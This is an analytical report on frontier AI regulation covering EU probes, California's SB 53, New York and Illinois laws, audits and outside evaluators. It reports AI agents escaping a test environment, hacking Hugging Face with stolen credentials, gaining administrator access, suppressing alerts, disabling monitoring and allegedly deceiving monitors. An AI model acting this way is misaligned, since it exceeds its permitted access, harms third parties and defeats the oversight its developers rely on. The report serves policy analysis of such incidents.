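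Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. The AI Office judged the documents that the two companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In early November it sent both companies more specific questions, asking how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission received their replies on 24 November.

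On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By then, the Commission had not fined anyone under these rules or found a company in breach of them.

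The cases could depend on whether the Act applies to models still in testing. Some legal experts argue that it covers only models on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, which he said had happened with Hugging Face. If he is right, the Commission could punish a developer after an escape but might have no power to demand better precautions beforehand.

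Bloomberg's sources suggest a broader argument that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. The code supports this argument, because its signatories accept that they should manage risks during development, before a model reaches the market. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, so a court may have to decide.

Any such case could take years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years.

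### What companies have done differently

The clearest change is that developers now give a public authority information they once kept private. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission also says it has received information from developers since 2025 and held "technical compliance dialogues" to improve how they assess and reduce risks. It has not published what developers changed as a result.

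Incident reporting is incomplete. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A company has not necessarily broken the rules if the press reports an incident first, because the incident may not have been serious enough to require a report or the deadline may not have passed.

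Outsiders can check little about compliance with the code. Mistral, for example, has signed it but had no published safety framework as of June 2026. The public cannot tell whether Mistral has given the AI Office a confidential framework or considers none of its models to have systemic risk.

xAI finished its framework in August 2025, the month the Act's duties began and shortly after it signed the safety chapter. But it had also missed the Seoul deadline in February, so it had two reasons to publish, and the timing does not show how much each one mattered.

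The break-ins of summer 2026 show that a year of legal duties without enforcement did not prevent serious failures. They are weaker evidence about duties backed by fines, because the Commission gained the power to fine only after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the break-ins. OpenAI's September incident came later, but the Commission had then held its new powers for less than two months.

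## California's SB 53 and the Hugging Face breach

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their plans for reducing severe risks and to follow those plans, whereas the EU's AI Act requires them to reduce the risks.

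The law is a compromise. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts to advise on an alternative. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 followed, and AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls it a "weaker sequel".

### Which developers it covers

SB 53 applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. The law also counts operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens just passes the EU's threshold but would need more than eight times as much computing power to pass California's.

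The statute places more duties on "large frontier developers", meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
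| Not silence or punish whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments when releasing a model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for concerns | No | Yes |

The fines in SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but the statute sets no fine for it.

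The revenue test also leaves a gap. A new company could raise several billion dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it sold anything. SB 53 would not require it to have a safety framework, because investment is not revenue. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but a company like this might be large and at the frontier.

### What a framework has to contain

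A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten things:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's best practices
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them
3. applying safeguards based on those tests
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
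5. using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure that staff carry all this out
10. managing the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The list covers most of what companies promised in Seoul, and internal use more explicitly. But SB 53 sets none of the thresholds, requires no particular test and does not specify when a company must stop. Each company decides how much risk to accept and writes that into its own framework.

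The law's main innovation is to legally require large developers to "comply with" the frameworks they write. Under the White House and Seoul commitments, a company that ignored its own framework risked only its reputation.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that skips an outside test violates its framework if it wrote that it "will" have outsiders test each model, but not if it wrote "may." To tell whether the law is working, observers therefore have to check whether frameworks become vaguer as well as whether companies follow them.

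A company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its justification. On that wording, it could weaken a safeguard, release a model under the revised framework and tell the public a few weeks later. Until then, competitors would not know which version it was following.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must say what kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

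### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports, so a company attacked by an AI agent could report the incident without waiting for the developer to do so. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

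These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary without names. Outsiders may learn how many incidents happened but probably not which companies were responsible, so the reports will do little to help rivals judge each other's conduct.

Whistleblowers are another source of information. SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. SB 53 does not protect them if they tell a journalist, and it does not cover an engineer with no responsibility for these risks, although California's general whistleblower law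 may still protect that engineer.

A protected employee who sues over retaliation must first show that speaking up probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees. The rule matters because employees can see when a company ignores its framework long before anyone outside can.

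### How much a violation costs

Under SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it.

A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue earns that much in about 13 minutes. The EU could fine a company with €40 billion in annual revenue up to €1.2 billion.

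Suppose that releasing a model a month early, without the safeguards in its framework, would earn a company an extra $100 million. If the company has a 50% chance of paying the maximum penalty of $1 million, one violation costs it $500,000 on average. At those odds, it would take 200 violations to cancel the gain. SB 53 does not define how to count violations, so the total could depend on whether a court counts each missing safeguard, each model or each day as a new one.

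A court finding against a company could cost it more than the fine if customers or insurers took the finding seriously. But the fine alone is too small to deter a company that expects to profit from skipping a safeguard.

### OpenAI's "ambiguous" framework

The duty to follow one's own framework came into dispute within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against deception that the group said OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it said this model had not shown.

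The release violated the framework, and therefore the law, if the Midas Project's reading is right, but not if OpenAI's is. SB 53 creates no body that could settle the question before a release. The Attorney General would have to sue, and a court would have to interpret a company's own policy.

The statute offers OpenAI only limited protection if the company was honestly mistaken. A false statement does not violate the law if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but the duty to comply with the framework has no such exception. OpenAI wrote the framework and could have removed the ambiguity before it released the model.

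How a court interprets ambiguous wording in one safety framework would affect how companies write others. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, and treating safety frameworks the same way would give companies a reason to write clearly. Accepting any reasonable reading the company preferred would instead make vague wording its safest choice.

### What happened at Hugging Face

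In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. One of the models had not been released, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. Agents running on these models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

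About 700 agents took part in the breach over roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no effect on other models, datasets or applications that its customers use.

OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Any reporting deadline under SB 53 or the EU's code would have started only then. OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July and later paused some of its training.

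### Why the breach may not be a reportable incident

Critics say SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach, even though an attack by hundreds of escaped AI agents seems like the kind of event the law was meant to bring to the state's attention. The law defines a critical safety incident as any one of four things, most of which require physical injury or enormous damage.

| What developers must report | Does the breach fit? |
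|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them, that causes death or injury | No. Nobody reported a death or injury. |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Probably not. The harm was far below the scale in the statute. |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody reported a death or injury. |
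| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly. It depends on what the agents did and how a court reads each condition. |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count toward the $1 billion. The model must also do one of several things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The agents at Hugging Face did both, but no public account puts the damage anywhere near $1 billion.

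A risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage has not really materialised if neither happened, although someone could argue that the law requires a report of any harm from such a risk, however small. The agents' conduct may have shown that such a disaster was possible without making the breach reportable.

The clause on deception is the closest fit because it does not require an injury. The agents clearly got around OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that they used "deceptive techniques against" OpenAI, since an agent can get around controls without misleading the people who built them. California alleges that OpenAI's models conceal misbehaviour and try to deceive monitors, but that general allegation does not establish what the agents did in July.

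OpenAI might also say that the breach happened during an evaluation of hacking skills, in which models were supposed to look for ways into computer systems. The state could reply that the law exempts only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and that a test of whether a model can hack a practice target is not designed to make it deceive its own developer.

Finally, the deception has to demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents attacking a real company is good evidence of that, but the statute provides no way to measure the increase, so a developer could use this clause to justify either reporting the breach or staying silent. OpenAI publicly announced the breach sooner than the 15-day deadline would have required, so the narrow definition did not keep it secret in this case.

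It matters more for incidents that nobody outside the company notices. According to Xinhua, California says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI disclosed at most a third of them. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these were self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Many may have been minor, but that is hard to judge without a report on each.

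Other parts of SB 53 could have revealed some of this. A member of OpenAI's safety staff who had seen agents escaping could have had reasonable cause to believe that they posed a catastrophic danger and gone to the Attorney General, even if no reportable incident had occurred. The summaries of risks from internal use might also have mentioned weak containment. If OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework while testing the models, it would have violated SB 53 whether or not the breach was reportable.

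### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The state accuses them of developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about it. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws of general application, not SB 53:

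- The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission.
- The law on public nuisance covers interference with rights that a community or a considerable number of people share. The state argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this danger outweighs its social value.

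SB 53 could still be relevant, because a plaintiff can generally use a violation of another statute to show that a business practice was "unlawful". But neither Xinhua nor International Business Times UK describes such a claim.

The complaint covers more than the attack on Hugging Face. It alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to the Associated Press, Bonta also cited OpenAI's own report, from early October, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

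Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Pusateri has a point about fairness, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations during tests. But that point may not help OpenAI much in court, because a danger that every major developer has identified is harder to call unforeseeable, at least if they identified it before July. Bonta said OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News.

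OpenAI's better argument is that the actual harm was limited. The attack reached five customer datasets at one company, and a nuisance claim has to concern a considerable number of people. The state therefore relies heavily on the harm that further escapes could cause. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that the Attorney General's office wants to prevent future crises such as attacks on power grids and hospitals. The court will have to decide how much weight to give harm that has not yet happened.

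The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, and that the known attacks therefore "may just be the tip of the iceberg". OpenAI told Myrow that it had briefed the office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. Both accounts could be accurate if the briefings did not answer the detailed questions.

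### What the suit could achieve

The state wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation and held both defendants responsible for all of them, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The total could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every person who relied on a misleading statement.

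The other remedies are more important. The state wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained unfairly and give up any profits from the alleged violations, although it may be hard to show how much profit came from unsafe testing. It also wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

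SB 53, California's frontier AI law, provides for fines against developers that break its transparency and reporting rules, but it does not mention orders of this kind. Its ban on false statements is also narrower, covering only statements about catastrophic risk and a company's compliance with its own framework. California may therefore be able to do more about unsafe testing under an older consumer law and nuisance law than under SB 53.

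Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand evidence from the other before trial. That evidence may stay private if the case settles early. The state's investigation has already produced some information. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, and its complaint gives a figure of more than 80 incidents, which OpenAI had not published.

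A lawsuit is a slow way to get this information, and this one began only after a serious breach had become public. Other developers will remain unsure what the law requires of them until a judge decides. A court order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors, although they might change their practices to avoid being sued.

The Sunday after he filed the suit, Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. Other authorities may follow him. A coalition of 15 states has demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and Myrow reports that the states told it to preserve its records of the breach. The Federal Trade Commission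 has also opened an investigation of the industry.

### Proposals to strengthen the law

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the basic design of SB 53. Companies know the most about their own models, so the law relies on them to design their precautions and disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. The evidence should also help lawmakers decide whether stricter rules are necessary.

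The report recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure that the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Two people who worked on the report have since joined developers that the law covers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the advisers, is at OpenAI.

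For now, SB 53 relies more on trusting companies' reports than on verifying them. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, but the statute does not give it the power to test a model or demand the evidence behind a company's summary. The Attorney General needed a subpoena to investigate OpenAI.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) is more critical. It scored SB 53 against ten principles, such as safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, so it will naturally do badly on principles it was not designed to enforce. But the analysis rightly raises the question of whether disclosure is enough when the risk is catastrophic.

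The incident definition would be the easiest part to fix. California could require developers to report any serious case in which a model breaks into someone else's system, whether or not anyone is hurt. The EU's code already has a similar rule, with a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. California could also require reports when a loss of control damages property. The legislature has already used broader wording in SB 53's whistleblower chapter, where a separate list of critical safety incidents includes property damage from the theft of model weights.

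SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not require the department to review what counts as an incident.

If a broader definition made developers report every time an agent stepped outside its instructions, the office could receive so many trivial reports that it missed the important ones. Ziosi and her colleagues list how to triage incident information among the choices that will shape how California manages these risks. A rule limited to serious unauthorised access would cover the attack on Hugging Face without requiring a report about every misbehaving agent.

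### How New York's law differs

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents, but it is stricter in several ways. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office within New York's financial regulator to oversee large developers.

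The new office may be the most useful difference, because a permanent staff can get to know the companies and notice when a report looks wrong. The higher penalty changes little, because a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in $3 million in about 39 minutes. A shorter deadline helps only with incidents the law defines as reportable.

### The case against state regulation

SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Opponents of state regulation see this as the start of a patchwork of different rules that companies must follow. President Trump made that argument in a December 2025 executive order, which also objected that the burden falls especially on start-ups and that some states regulate activity beyond their borders.

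The argument about start-ups is weak against SB 53. Few start-ups can afford to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and those with revenue below $500 million escape most of the duties. Different reporting deadlines are also manageable, because a company that reports within 72 hours meets California's deadline too. SB 53 also includes provisions to limit the patchwork. It bars California's cities and counties from adopting rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept reporting under an equivalent federal standard.

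The objection about borders is harder to answer. If a California judge tells OpenAI how to build and test its models, the order will affect users everywhere, because OpenAI is unlikely to develop a separate model for California. People in other states can't vote on the officials who write and enforce these rules. Newsom described SB 53 as a way to shape AI policy "beyond our borders".

California also has a large financial stake in the companies it regulates. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. This could tempt the state to go easy on its biggest companies, though Bonta's suit suggests that it has not always done so.

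Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has not provided an alternative. In November 2025 a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress, urging it not to override state AI laws. The group included attorneys general from Republican-led states such as Utah, Tennessee and Louisiana, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*. The letter is strong evidence that states want to keep their powers, but it focused on scams, deepfakes and harm to children, so it is weaker evidence that they support laws like SB 53.

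A federal law with the same duties would avoid most of these objections and could draw on national security expertise that states lack. It would displace SB 53, which does not apply where federal law overrides it. But Congress could also override state laws without replacing them with anything comparable. If the ban on state laws were worded broadly enough, it might also prevent states from bringing suits like California's.

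## Independent audits of AI developers

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but it doesn't send anyone to check that they do. An independent auditor could. Suppose a framework promises that outside experts will test every new model before staff use it widely inside the company. To find out whether the company kept this promise, an auditor needs:

- a standard to check against, which here is the wording of the framework. If it doesn't explain what "widely" means, the auditor cannot work out when the test was due.
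- access to the test results and to records of who used the model and when
- enough expertise to recognise a test that was too easy
- independence, so that reporting a breach costs the auditor nothing
- a reader who can act on the report, such as a regulator, a customer or a competitor
- a consequence for the company if it broke the promise.

Developers' existing outside testing meets only some of these requirements. OpenAI has let other organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and it arranged outside tests of GPT-5 for abilities such as deception and hacking. The EU's code also requires outside tests of the most advanced models. These tests can show what a model is able to do, but not whether the company followed its framework.

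Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, requires developers to hire an auditor. California's AB 1405 and SB 813, passed the same year, regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| Who may audit? | A third party with experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety | From 2029, only auditors on a state register | Any auditor, but the state will designate some as experts |
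| Who pays? | The developer, which also chooses the auditor | The company may pay | The company may pay, at market rates |
| What becomes public? | A summary and a redacted audit report | Details of the auditor, but not the audit | The state's criteria for designating auditors |
| Legal benefit of an audit | None | None | A court may take it into account |

### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law made Illinois the third US state to regulate frontier AI developers and the first to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

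Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats much of SB 53. It covers the same companies, requires frameworks on the same ten topics and defines critical safety incidents in the same way, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not count under either law. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalties are the same as New York's.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's section on frameworks, which also covers reports on new models and misleading statements. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported every incident, unless the company also promises in its framework to do so.

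The company must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The auditor writes a signed report on whether the company "substantially complied", where it deviated and why, and how well its internal controls work. The report must also assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority, which could reveal a problem that a list of completed tests would miss.

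Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company chooses what to redact, for example to protect trade secrets or security, and must explain its redactions. State officials can ask to see the report, but the Act lets the company keep the redactions in the copy it gives them. The Attorney General may therefore need a subpoena to read the redacted passages.

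A company faces no penalty for a bad audit report, but it does for failing to follow the framework, and the audit gives the state evidence of that failure. However, the penalty is small. In the earlier example, a company earns an extra $100 million by releasing a model without the promised safeguards. If audits raised its chance of paying the maximum penalty for a first violation from 10% to 90%, the expected penalty would rise from $100,000 to $900,000, still less than 1% of the gain.

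The audits may do more good in a stag hunt, where companies would take precautions if they could trust their rivals to do the same. A published audit report could provide that trust if the redactions leave enough detail. But the report could arrive too late, because the Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit and a developer may release several models between audits.

Passing an audit does not protect a company from lawsuits. The company could avoid a separate Illinois audit only if the state recognised a federal scheme with equivalent requirements, including independent audits, and the company chose to follow it.

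### California's rules for auditors

Both California laws were finalised on 9 September 2026. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. This would probably include checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework. From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out such an audit without registering.

Registration is not an exam. Auditors describe their methods, list any certifications and pay a fee, and the state makes clear that it does not endorse them. The rules on independence are more demanding. Auditors may not:

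- audit a system or process that they helped to design or run
- assign anyone who worked for the company on the matter under audit in the previous 12 months
- negotiate for a job with the company while taking part in the audit.

An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. The legislature dropped that rule, so a company can hire its auditor the day after the audit ends. An auditor who hopes for such a job has a reason to be lenient. Licensed accounting firms can instead follow their profession's independence rules.

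AB 1405 requires the auditor to tell the company about any gaps in the evidence, but it does not require anyone to publish the report. The state can investigate complaints against auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the Attorney General.

SB 813 is meant to help companies identify the better auditors. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also set out how an organisation can lose its designation, for example over a conflict of interest or poor security.

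### How SB 813 changed

When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in February 2025, the bill offered developers a much bigger reward. Private bodies called multi-stakeholder regulatory organisations would have certified AI systems. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, certification would have created a legal presumption that might protect a developer if someone sued over harm from a certified model.

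As it stood in January 2026, the bill would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists an organisation called Fathom as the bill's source. A later draft, analysed in the California State Assembly's *SB 813*, kept the commission and counted assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as audits. The final law has neither the commission nor the legal presumption. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

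The original presumption would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification voluntarily. It would also have encouraged them to look for the most lenient certifier and made it harder for people harmed by a badly checked model to win in court. Dropping the presumption avoids these problems but leaves developers with little reason to hire a designated auditor. Illinois may create some demand, because large developers will need auditors there from 2028.

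### The evaluators inside OpenAI

Developers have also voluntarily promised to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI announced its first four agreements on 16 November, the day California sued the company. According to a quote in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which the company promised independent assessments of its safety controls.

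| Evaluator | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six researchers for four months, with selected models, code, training data and records |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
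| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, test results and safety documents |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor training and fix problems | Researchers working inside OpenAI with Goodfire's own analysis software |

Apollo has the most clearly defined task. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. The second and third claims are harder to rely on if the fourth is false, because a model that can hide its reasoning might have a clean record only because nobody caught it.

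METR chooses its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two organizations have tentatively agreed to a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce may return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with deeper access.

OpenAI decides much of what Apollo's evaluators see. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI selects them. OpenAI can also withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable.

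Apollo will publish two reports under similar terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain how the missing evidence weakens its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes these terms and adds that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main readers are OpenAI's researchers.

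Apollo's terms are better than some that evaluators accepted earlier. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of an open-weight model, gpt-oss, under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval for what METR published. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks studying OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings, and the public got a broad summary (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

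The new arrangements still fall well short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks the evaluators are well chosen, but notes that they cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and will not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. In that sense, the agreements provide for evaluations rather than audits, and they set no fixed standard and no consequence for a bad result.

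Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, said that in the week he left, evaluators were still negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. All three argue that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They know the company well but are in a dispute with it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar case, and notes that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The published terms do contain the limits these critics object to.

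### How much assurance each arrangement gives

Checks described as "independent" differ greatly, so researchers have proposed scales for grading them. One scale has four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from an auditor examining a system for a limited time to continuous verification that works even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

Another scale grades how much access evaluators get. At its top level, they get comprehensive information and "white-box" access, meaning they can examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. This level is suggested for models much more capable than earlier ones, or when the decision to release a model depends on the results.

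OpenAI's agreements fit best at the lowest level of the four-level scale. The Apollo and Transluce assessments last weeks or months, METR's covers a single training run, and OpenAI has considerable control over what evaluators see. An Illinois audit would probably start near the bottom too, because it would happen only once a year. It could rank higher if the auditor used its right to all necessary material to compare what managers said with the company's records.

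Giving evaluators ongoing access like an employee's would come closest to the top level, because evaluators who can read internal messages and talk to anyone would be much harder to mislead than visitors who meet selected staff. Anthropic's pledge could therefore reach a higher level than OpenAI's current agreements, if Anthropic carries it out in full.

More access does not always give the public more assurance. Goodfire can study the internals of OpenAI's models, the kind of access rated highest on the second scale, but it works mainly to help OpenAI fix them.

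### When the company pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Illinois prohibits fees that depend on the result, and SB 813 sets the same expectation for the auditors that California designates. But suppose an audit firm earns $5 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for five more years. A critical report could cost it $25 million in future fees, even if its current fee doesn't depend on the result.

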